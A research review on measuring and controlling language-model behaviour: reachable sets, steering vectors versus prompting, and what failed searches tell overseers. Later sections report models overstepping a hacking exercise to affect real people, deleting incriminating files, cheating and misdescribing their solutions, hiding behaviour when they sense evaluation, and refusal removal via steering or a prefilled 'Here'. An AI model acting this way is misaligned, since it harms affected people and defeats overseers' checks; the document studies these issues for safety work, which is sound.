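### Estimating reachable sets by sampling

One way to measure control over text is to sample what the model writes, ignoring its internal states. *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), treats a conversation as a control system. Each turn is a time step, each user message is an input, and a readout is a measurement of the reply, such as string length. The *reachable set* from a given opening contains every readout value that some permitted sequence of messages can produce in a given number of turns.

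A value may be reachable from most openings but not all. The *α-controllable set* contains the values reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of the openings. For example, if a five-character reply is reachable from three of four equally likely openings, a length of five belongs to the 0.25-controllable set.

No formula gives these sets for a real model, so the toolkit estimates them. It sorts the readout values into N bins, draws m random inputs and records which bins the replies fall into. The method needs

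m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N)/log(1 − p))

Here the method is expected to find every bin whose probability is at least p, and δ is the permitted chance of missing any such bin. If a bin has probability p, all m samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one such bin is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and the formula keeps this bound below δ.

With 10 bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the method needs 528 samples. To find bins that only one input in a million reaches, it needs about 5.3 million samples. The bound's main advantage is that it makes no assumptions about how the model works, but it covers only outcomes that are reasonably common under the chosen distribution of inputs.

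"Unreachable" is therefore too strong a word for the bins that sampling misses. Amo Alonso and Pavone write of such a region that "no admissible sequence of interventions can push this model's output there". The bound supports only the weaker claim that random inputs rarely lead there. A deliberate search might quickly find an input that does. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could reach the formality values they requested.

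The estimate of the controllable set can also miss values that belong in it, because Cheng and colleagues keep only the values they observe from every sampled opening, which is stricter than their definition. In their formality experiment they used α = 0.1 and sampled 61 openings, with 204 trials for each. A value that is reachable from 95 percent of openings belongs in the 0.1-controllable set, but has only about a 4 percent chance of being reachable from all 61. Readers can therefore trust the estimate more when it includes a value than when it leaves one out. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a version that keeps values found from a large enough share of the openings, which matches the definition better.

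The experiments use prompts as inputs, although the definitions would also allow edits to activations. For the formality task, the team asked for a story with a formality between 0 and 1 and scored the result with a classifier. They then told the model the requested score, the actual score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. None of the three models (SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B) covered the whole range within five turns, and all leaned toward formal text. When the first request included five examples, Qwen and Gemma covered the whole range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM covered 57 percent of it. Even with this feedback, the models often overshot the requested score.

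A model that ignored every request and wrote with random formality would eventually land in every bin and get full coverage, so the team also measured the average gap between the requested and actual scores. For Qwen with five examples, the median gap was 0.09. In a separate comparison of Qwen3 models without examples, coverage rose with size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random formality.

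Results on counting varied just as much. Gemma was almost perfect at writing strings of a requested length, from one to ten characters. Image generators were also tested on requests for 0 to 20 copies of an object, using 80 kinds of object. The best generator, FLUX-s, produced more objects when asked for more, with a median correlation above 0.9, but its median error was about 3.5 objects. Control over one readout is therefore weak evidence of control over another, even in the same model.

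### Which behaviors steering vectors move

Steering vectors supply little information per prompt, so they avoid the problem of the dictating editor. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of steering vectors with other methods, *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and tried to make the models work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave every answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

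The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply. An answer that is fluent and full of bridges but ignores the instruction gets ratings of 2, 2 and 0, and a final score of 0. For each concept, the team used five of ten instructions to choose the strength of the push and the other five to test it.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Wu and colleagues introduced the only activation-editing method that came close, which trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts but did worse at steering, another case where finding a concept in the activations didn't translate into controlling behavior.

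*Sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into a large dictionary of directions without labeled examples, did worse still. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that part of the ranking, reporting that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on Gemma 2 9B, using AxBench's ratings and concepts from Stack Exchange forums.

An average over hundreds of concepts hides which kinds of behavior are easy to steer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed each steering vector as a difference of mean activations at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly the answers showed the behavior.

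| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a disposition but is less able to supply knowledge. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the same model imitated public figures well when prompted. One fixed vector at one layer apparently can't elicit everything such an imitation needs. The ranking is also uncertain, because when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, personas and simple matters of style peaked highest, above personality traits and misaligned behavior.

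Stronger steering helped only up to a point, beyond which both the behavior and the quality of the text weakened. Across all steered answers, the average relevance rating was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages may include steering well past the best strength, so they probably overstate the damage at a carefully chosen strength.

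How much accuracy a model loses under steering also depends on the behavior. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters while they answered general-knowledge questions. Steering toward conciseness or diplomacy had little effect, because the answers were already concise and diplomatic, and accuracy stayed within 5 to 10 points of its normal level. Steering toward emotional or creative behavior had strong effects but caused accuracy to collapse. If the permitted edits must preserve accuracy, an editor may be unable to use steering for the behaviors that respond to it most.

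A vector can also work on average and fail on many individual prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) trained vectors on 250 examples per dataset and tested them on 500 others. On about a third of the test prompts, steering made the desired answer less likely. The share ranged from 3 percent in the best dataset to 50 percent in the worst. An average can hide these failures. If a vector raises the probability of the desired answer by 0.3 on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest, the average is still a gain of 0.13.

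A share of 50 percent means that the direction of the vector's effect is no more predictable than a coin toss. Reversing the vector's sign wouldn't help, as it would if the vector reliably did the opposite of what it should.

The best predictor of successful steering so far is whether the activations of paired training examples differ in a consistent direction. Across 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured the angle between each pair's difference and the average difference, which serves as the steering vector. Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer prompts in datasets where the differences lined up.

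For example, if the two members of one pair differ by (1, 0.1) and those of another differ by (1, −0.1), the average difference is (1, 0), which is close to both. If the differences are instead (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), the average is (0.1, 0). This is nearly at right angles to both, so there's little reason to expect it to work on a new prompt.

Bas and Novak found that a different measure, the size of the gap between positive and negative examples, had almost no correlation with success (−0.045). The two findings are compatible, because a large gap can come from examples that point in many directions. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that how easily refusal can be steered also depends strongly on the context.

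Finally, a vector may change a different behavior from the one it was built for. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) trained vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk-taking and deference to the user. Every vector mainly increased autonomy and reduced deference, whatever its target. The table shows how three of them changed the agent's actions.

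| Vector | Total actions | Asked the user | Searched the web | Ran code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Autonomy | 111 | 5% | 44% | 48% |
| Tool use | 213 | 6% | 88% | 5% |
| Deference | 87 | 16% | 63% | 15% |

The vectors did have distinct effects, since one led mostly to web searches and another to a mixture of searching and running code. But the deference vector made the agent consult the user far less often. A researcher who measured only the total number of actions would have seen an effect but missed that the vector reduced deference instead of increasing it.

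## States reached by editing and states reached by prompting

Prompting did better than any activation edit in AxBench, even though unrestricted edits can control almost every word a model writes. An edit can change any activation at any layer by any amount, whereas a prompt can only supply vectors from a fixed table, one per token, at the network's input. The prompt affects higher layers only through what the model computes from those vectors.

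But a prompt has an advantage over a single steering vector. Each of its tokens has its own vector at every layer, and later tokens can attend to all of them, so a short instruction can affect different words of the answer in different ways.

### Control theory applied to prompts

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) were the first to treat prompting as a control problem, in *Taming AI Bots*. The state is the text in the context window, and the inputs are the user's messages. Because a model that samples its tokens has some chance of writing almost any sentence, they call a model controllable only if some input makes it almost certain to produce a chosen sentence. They consider only "meaningful" sentences, those someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet.

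Soatto and colleagues conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable, but their conclusion depends on a very strong condition. When one token in the context varies and the rest stay fixed, each possible next token must result from exactly one choice of that token. They postulate that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings one-to-one, but don't show that real models meet the condition. They call this postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis.

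In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) object that the restriction to meaningful sentences excludes gibberish, which a user can type too. They define the *reachable output set* of a text as all the outputs that some added prompt makes the model write next, given that the model always picks its most probable token and the user may not type the desired output. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a dataset if prompts of at most k tokens reach at least a fraction 1 − ε of the targets.

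They also proved a limit for a single attention head. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it reads. If a user adds k prompt tokens to a fixed text, those tokens must cancel any part of the text's contribution that lies at right angles to the target output. Each token can cancel only a limited amount γ, so the target is unreachable if

length of the part to cancel > kγ, where γ = e^α σM/g

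Here M is the maximum length of a prompt token's vector, and σ is the largest factor by which the head can stretch it. Before the head scales its attention weights to sum to 1, they are at most e^α for each prompt token and g in total for the fixed text. Suppose the text alone gives an output of (3, 4), the target lies along (1, 0) and γ is 0.5. The part to cancel is (0, 4), which has length 4, so the prompt needs at least eight tokens.

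This limit doesn't apply to a whole transformer, and an output that passes the test may still be unreachable. The limit may also be very loose, since e^α is already about 22,000 when α is 10.

Bhargava and colleagues tested what prompts can reach in practice. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B output a chosen next token after a passage from Wikipedia.

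| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The one that actually came next | Over 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 that the model ranked highest | Over 85% in all three models |
| One chosen evenly from the whole ranking | 46% in Falcon-7B |

The first result is the least surprising, because a language model often already ranks the true next token near the top. The last result is more informative, because it shows that a low probability is poor evidence that a token is hard to reach. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the lowest-ranked tokens the most likely next token, and among the tokens that the search reached, rank had almost no relation to the prompt length needed.

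The 46 percent is a lower bound because the search tried only a tiny fraction of Falcon-7B's possible ten-token prompts, which number about 10⁴⁸. As with the sampling in GenCtrl, a failed search doesn't prove that an output is unreachable.

### Continuous inputs at the bottom

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that for almost all weights, a user who can feed in any vectors, not just those in the token table, can produce every possible set of final states. The limits on prompts therefore don't come from having to enter at the network's input.

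The proof relies on normalization, which limits the size of what a layer reads and therefore how much it can add to the stream. Suppose the stream is a single number and a layer changes it by at most M. An input of y − M gives an output of at most y, and an input of y + M gives at least y. The output varies continuously with the input, so some input in between gives exactly y. A fixed-point theorem extends this to vectors, and the argument then applies to each layer in turn.

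Jiang and Haghtalab used such inputs to make GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained. They note that their theorems don't apply to ordinary prompts, whose tokens are discrete.

### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that prompting cannot reach steered states because prompts are made of discrete tokens. Their argument has four steps.

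1. **Prompts are countable.** The vocabulary and the context window are finite, so a model has a finite number of prompts. At a given layer, they produce a finite number of points in a continuous space.
2. **Transformers are real-analytic in their weights.** Near any setting of the weights, a power series gives the state exactly. If a function of this kind isn't zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set with no volume. For example, θ² and θ + 2 are equal only at θ = −1 and θ = 2, and a randomly drawn θ has no chance of being exactly either.
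3. **Distinct prompts almost surely give distinct states.** "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights at the start of training. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, took the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the weights. They found one setting at which it isn't zero, so it is zero only on a set with no volume. They also proved that gradient descent can't move the weights into that set, except with probability zero.
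4. **The same reasoning applies to a steered state.** A difference-of-means vector is built from averages of the model's own activations, so it is an analytic function of the weights too. The squared distance between a steered state and any prompt's state is therefore almost surely not zero.

An editor can make two prompts' states match at one token by adding to one of them a vector equal to their difference. Mishra and colleagues show that if the editor keeps adding that vector, the two runs almost surely differ again at the next token.

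The proof for difference-of-means vectors has a gap. It assumes there is no position at which all the prompts in one of the two sets have the same token, but prompts for chat models usually begin with the same special token. The gap is probably repairable, because the proof only needs one setting of the weights without a match.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem is about real numbers, while a computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits. At 16 bits per number, a state of 4,096 numbers has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, so some of them must share a last-token state. Such matches still seem to be extremely rare among ordinary prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no match in any model they tested. In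 Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that produces an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

The first search used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens at the first position until one gives the recorded state, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. On unedited activations, it recovered every prompt, and the correct tokens gave states at near-zero distance from the recorded ones. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because even the closest token's state was far from the steered state. This rules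 out any prompt that matches the steered run position by position from the start, but not a longer prompt that reaches the steered states at later positions.

When the team picked the closest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, even with strong steering. But the original token's state can be the closest and still be far from the steered state. Suppose the original token's state is (0, 0), another token's is (3, 0), and steering adds (0, 10). The steered state is 10 from the original and about 10.4 from the other, so the original is still the closest, even though the two tokens' states are only 3 apart.

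In the second search, the team put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before each test request, then measured the distance between the resulting states and the steered ones. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though 32 or 64 examples often stopped the model from refusing. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance changed less as examples were added, but it never came close to zero.

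Mishra and colleagues infer that examples and steering work by different mechanisms. The distances are weak evidence for this, because 64 examples also change the state in ways unrelated to refusal. Suppose steering moves the state from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and the examples move it to (3, 8). The examples have increased the distance to the steered state from 3 to 8, but both methods have moved the state equally far in the first direction, which could be the one that controls refusal. Comparing the states along the refusal vector would be a better test.

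### Same state, nearby state, same behavior

A prompt can match a steered run in three ways:

- *Same state*: every number in the two states is equal.
- *Nearby state*: the difference between the two states is below a stated limit.
- *Same behavior*: both answers meet the condition that defines the behavior.

The theorem rules out only a prompt that produces exactly the same internal states as steering. It applies even to a steering vector of length 10⁻¹², which would almost never change a word of the answer. Mishra and colleagues write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but the theorem supports this only if "behavior" means the exact internal states.

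A behavior usually corresponds to a region of states. For example, suppose the top token's logit is 1 higher than the runner-up's, and their output vectors differ by a vector of length 2. Then changing the final state by less than 0.5 can't reverse their order. Even if no prompt produces a particular state in such a region, some prompt may produce another state in it and so lead to the same behavior.

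The clearest example of the same behavior from different states is a copying test. The team showed Llama 3.2 1B a steered answer and told it to repeat the answer. The model repeated it word for word, but its activations still didn't match those of the steered run. The prompt had to contain the whole answer, so it is comparable to editing the activations to force every token.

A shorter text can also have much the same effect as steering. Mishra and colleagues made models begin their answers with the word "Here" and counted how many of 572 harmful requests the models answered without a standard refusal phrase. In Llama 3 8B, this raised the share from 4 percent to 93 percent, while steering raised it to 99 percent. This isn't quite prompting, because many chat services don't let users write the start of an answer.

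Whether two behaviors count as the same also depends on how they are measured. In one case with 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B responded to a request for a hacking program by offering "a social media program to promote a secure network". A search for refusal phrases counts this as compliance, but someone who wanted the hacking program would not count it that way.

Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to natural ones. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, provide evidence that some edits come very close. They trained edits at every layer to imitate the effect of an instruction, with a strength that varied from token to token. In Llama 3.2 3B, they compared the edited states with the states produced by an instruction to be sycophantic. From layer 10 on, the edited states were closer to those prompted states than the states produced by other instructions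 to be sycophantic were. But a fixed vector applied at one layer left that layer's state farther from the prompted state than no edit did.

Any limit on how close a steered state comes to a prompted one also needs a suitable measure of distance, because edits of equal length can have very different effects on the model's predictions. A steered state could therefore be far from every state a prompt produces, yet have nearly the same effect on the predictions as one of them, or the reverse.

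### Reproducing a prompt with edits

Unrestricted edits to a model's activations can reproduce the effect of any prompt. Suppose an editor records a run on prompt P, then runs the model on a different prompt Q with the same number of tokens, replacing Q's token vectors at the bottom of the network with P's. The model then does the same calculations on the same numbers, so every later state and next-token probability matches the run on P.

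If P is longer than Q, Q has too few token positions to hold a copy of the whole run on P. The editor can still reproduce P's answer by overwriting the final state before each new token. Reproducing the internal states at the positions P and Q share requires edits at every layer, because each layer in the run on P can also use information from the extra tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte describe prompting as a set of such edits, which differ from token to token. Each edit is the state with the instruction minus the state without it.

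These edits don't need to carry more information than the prompt they replace, because the model computes the recorded activations from that prompt. Someone making the edits therefore doesn't need to know the answer in advance to match what a prompt can do.

If prompts have a maximum length, editing a model's activations can produce answers that no prompt can. For example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens and 10⁵⁵ possible answers of eleven tokens. A model that always picks its most probable token gives one answer per prompt, so these prompts can produce at most about one in 100,000 of those answers. Unrestricted editing can produce all of them, except any containing a token that no edit can make the most probable.

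Restricted edits have no such guarantee. Heyman and Vandeputte compared several kinds of edit with prompting on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted each kind of edit so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table shows the average trait scores out of 100.

| Model | Difference of means, one layer | Trained fixed vector, one layer | Trained fixed vectors, all layers | Strength varies by token, all layers | Prompting |
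|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 57.4 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 50.1 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 48.8 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Editing every layer closed most of the gap. Varying the strength by token helped single-layer edits more, raising their scores to between 61 and 75.

Formatting instructions were harder to replace with edits. Across four models, prompts produced the requested format 62 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 19 percent for a trained fixed vector at one layer and 7 to 12 percent with no instruction or edit. Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and one fixed vector can't specify a different number for each request.

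### How the sets overlap

The set of reachable states looks different from the set of reachable behaviors. Unrestricted edits to one token's state at one layer can reach every point in the state space, while prompts can reach only scattered points in it. Adding a fixed vector at different strengths moves the state along a straight line through the point the prompt produces without editing. If the vector's direction is random, that line almost surely misses the points produced by all other prompts.

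Unrestricted edits can again produce the largest set of behaviors, including every behavior that prompts can produce. A fixed steering vector can produce a smaller set, which partly overlaps with the set that prompts can produce. For many models, either a fixed vector or a prompt can get the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Prompts can also get a model to follow varied formatting instructions, which no fixed vector tested so far seems able to do.

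It's much harder to show that steering can produce a behavior that no prompt can, because the theorem about states doesn't settle this and no search can cover every prompt. One candidate comes from a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers trained to resist harmful changes to its activations. Steering stopped the model from refusing 91 percent of the requests, while starting its answers with "Here" never stopped it from refusing. However, Mishra and colleagues report only that one text-based attack.

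## What an unreachable behavior tells an overseer

Suppose a testing team tries thousands of edits to a model's activations, and none makes the model sabotage its user's work. This result alone can't show that the model is safe, or that some part of it lies beyond its overseers' control, because each conclusion depends on premises that the tests can't establish.

### The reassuring argument

In full, the argument that the model is safe goes like this:

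1. No tested edit moved the readout past its threshold.
2. The search was complete, so no permitted edit can do so.
3. The readout recognizes the behavior whenever it occurs.
4. The permitted edits cover ordinary use: whatever a prompt can make the model do, some permitted edit can too.
5. Therefore the model won't show the behavior in use.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the tests establish only the first of them.

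No search can be complete. Random sampling finds only fairly common outcomes, and a neuron that controls a behavior may work only within a narrow range of strengths. If a behavior appears on none of 100 randomly chosen prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the test would very probably miss the behavior, but a million uses would produce about 100 cases.

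The premise that edits cover ordinary use holds if the edits are unrestricted, because they can then reproduce the effect of any prompt. But unrestricted edits can also make a model write almost anything, so hardly any behavior would count as unreachable. Restricted edits leave more behaviors unreachable, but they can't reproduce everything that prompts can do. For example, an overseer who tested only a fixed steering vector on Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting instructions would have badly underestimated what any user could get the model to do by asking.

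Ordinary use also includes long tasks with real tools, which are hard to recreate by editing a run on a short prompt. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Its activations had not been edited. In its next system card, a report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic cited incidents of this kind when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

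The same incident shows how a readout can fail. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A readout based on these answers would have missed the attacks.

Human readers can also miss a behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 almost never seemed to cheat on a set of programming tasks. On a quick read, the few answers that an automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like grading errors. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code.

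A failed search is evidence that a behavior is absent, and that evidence is stronger the more often the same search succeeds when the behavior is present. An overseer can measure this success rate by running the search on models with a known problem, such as those described in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, which researchers trained to act differently under evaluation. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a hidden tendency of this kind. If the search finds the tendency in nine of ten models trained to have it, a failed search lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If it finds the tendency in only one of ten, the chance falls only to 18 percent. Even the 2 percent figure may be too low, because tendencies that researchers train in on purpose could be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

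### The worrying argument

The opposite argument is shorter. Overseers can't reach the behavior by editing activations, so they can't suppress it.

An overseer who can't produce a behavior by editing a model's activations may still be able to suppress it. In a linear model the two abilities go together, because if an edit raises a score by 1, the opposite edit lowers it by 1. In a real model, one can be possible without the other. For example, if a model already refuses a request almost every time, edits can remove refusals but hardly add any. So overseers who want to know whether they can suppress a behavior have to test that directly, on prompts where the behavior occurs.

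Even if they do and every edit fails, the argument holds only if they have no other means of control, and they have at least three.

*Retraining* changes the weights, and so changes the system itself. If the passage between the two rooms is sealed, no heater setting can warm the second room, but a builder can reopen the passage. However, training may teach a model to behave well only when it detects a test. Garg found that control energy rises during post-training, which makes a model harder to steer but not necessarily harder to train.

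*Filtering* controls what reaches the user without changing the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that have a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer Fable 5 queries on some risky topics. These safeguards take effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, including some with harmless requests. They have to recognize the topic, but no one has to find the internal direction behind a dangerous answer.

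*Limiting access* means restricting who can use the model and what the model can use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but only organizations that pass a verification program get Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests. A model without a connection can't attack outside systems, whatever its activations are.

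The argument for worrying is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download. Developers can retrain these models before release, but afterward a user can remove the filters and ignore the access rules. Even then, if steering fails, developers lose only one safeguard, which the same user could have switched off.

### Behaviors produced by editing

The converse error is to assume that users can trigger a behavior because an edit produced it, or that the model would show it without the edit. Mishra and colleagues warn against the first assumption. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make the edit, so it is a real method of attack on an open model. Users of a closed model can only send text, and the theorem on steered states doesn't establish whether some prompt produces the same behavior, so the overseer has to search for one.

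A behavior produced by an edit is better evidence of what the model would do without the edit if the edit recreates a condition that occurs in ordinary use. A strong push toward insults may not resemble any such condition. Removing a model's suspicion that it is being tested is more informative, because in ordinary use there is usually no test to suspect.

### Directions an overseer can move or see

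Kalman's four groups are useful for sorting the internal directions an overseer might worry about. In the table, the inputs are the permitted edits and the output is the model's text.

| Controllable | Observable | Example | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The direction that switches Llama 3 8B from English to Spanish | Steer along it and check the text |
| Yes | No | Factual concepts at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, where steering had no effect | Read it with a probe, and try steering at later layers |
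| No | Yes | A direction that only a secret phrase activates, when neither the permitted edits nor the test prompts activate it | Test more varied prompts, filter outputs during use, retrain |
| No | No | An early-layer direction that affects only later tokens, when edits enter at the last layer and tests stop after one token | Edit earlier layers, run longer tests, limit the model's tools |

A behavior triggered by a secret phrase is the most dangerous case, because "observable" sounds reassuring. The term means only that the text would change if the direction became active. The direction never becomes active in the tests, so the text looks normal. Once a user types the phrase, the behavior appears in the text, where a filter might catch it.

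The last row shows that a direction's group depends on the tests as well as the model. An overseer who moves the edits to an earlier layer and lets the model write 1,000 tokens may find that the same direction is both controllable and observable.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Controlling one internal direction has already helped overseers check a model's behavior. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone may be testing it. If a model behaves well only because of this awareness, tests make it look safer than it is.

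Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes this problem in 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. The model took no misaligned actions, but in over 80 percent of cases it wrote that the scenario might be a test.

The researchers then tried to suppress the awareness. They chose ten features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and built four more vectors by taking the difference in activations between paired prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation. They steered against one vector at a time, at every token. They tuned the strength by hand for the largest effect that kept the text coherent, and excluded garbled answers.

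All 14 vectors made the model mention a test less often. With most of them, the model took misaligned actions in 0 to 5 percent of scenarios, and the highest rates were 8 to 9 percent. Ten random features of the same length reduced mentions of testing by less and led to no misaligned actions. That covers about 1,000 runs if the researchers tested each random feature on all 100 scenarios.

The random features are good evidence that the misconduct didn't come from disturbance alone. They are a better match for the sparse autoencoder features than for the four vectors from prompt pairs, which varied in length. Some vectors may also have mixed evaluation awareness with something closer to ethics. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it less likely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the features seem to be about good or bad conduct.

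The effect also depended on the test.

| Evaluation | Mentioned a test, unedited | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the invented scenarios and over 40 percent of the sabotage tests without any editing. Evaluation awareness therefore explains part of Sonnet 4.5's good results but probably not most of the improvement. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training misbehaved more when the researchers suppressed its awareness, in some cases more than Sonnet 4. The later training apparently improved the model's conduct in a way that suppressing its awareness didn't undo, which is some evidence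 that retraining can change more than how a model behaves in tests.

The 8 to 9 percent figure comes from the most effective of 14 vectors, and the researchers tuned the edits for a large effect, so it doesn't estimate the rate of misconduct in real use. Other vectors, or edits at several layers, might produce a higher rate. In one scenario the edited model deleted incriminating files during routine tasks without writing anything about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have made the model take every available action, or may simply have made it reason less well.

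Reasoning may not be the whole explanation, though. In longer tests, where another AI model played out a situation with Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". The unedited model left the data alone. When the "Fake or suspicious content" feature was suppressed, Sonnet used the data while writing that this broke the rules. The increase in misconduct in these tests generally came from following harmful instructions, not from pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

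Experiments that change only text support the same conclusion. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which covert misbehavior increased when passages mentioning a test were removed from a model's reasoning, and decreased when such passages were inserted. In November 2026 peralice added one line to a task on which Fable 5.2 sometimes cheated, telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This is a tentative result from one task, and peralice chose the line from several because it seemed the most revealing. But it shows that one sentence can change some models' conduct much as the edits to Sonnet 4.5 did.

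The problem has grown since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and the Mythos 5 card adds that evaluation awareness is significant and doesn't always appear in the text. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes work in an earlier Mythos card that also went from detecting unspoken awareness to suppressing it.

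For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an AI investigator with interpretability tools checked transcripts of behavioral tests for signs that awareness of being evaluated had shaped a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. However, cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the model's card contains little or no estimate of whether this awareness made its conduct better or worse, or by how much. An overseer can observe a direction in the activations to see how often awareness is present, but has to control that direction to remove the awareness and find out what the model would have done without it.

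### Models that shift their own activations

Overseers who read a model's activations usually assume that the model isn't trying to change them. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far models can change their own activations on request. They asked 25 models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept such as bread. To get a direction for each concept, they subtracted the average activations for 99 other words from the concept's own. They then measured how far the residual stream moved along that direction during the copying.

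A single score combines six measures. Two are how strongly a model can raise a concept and whether the concept is present on every type of word. The other four are whether the model can place the concept in a chosen part of the sentence, put four requested intensities in the right order, push the concept below its normal level, and confine the change to a chosen layer. The table shows six of the models in order of size. The rise is measured in standard deviations of the normal variation between sentences.

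| Model | Parameters | Rise on request | Order of four intensities (rank correlation) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 4 billion | 10.3 | 0.97 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 14.0 | 1.00 | 0.538 |
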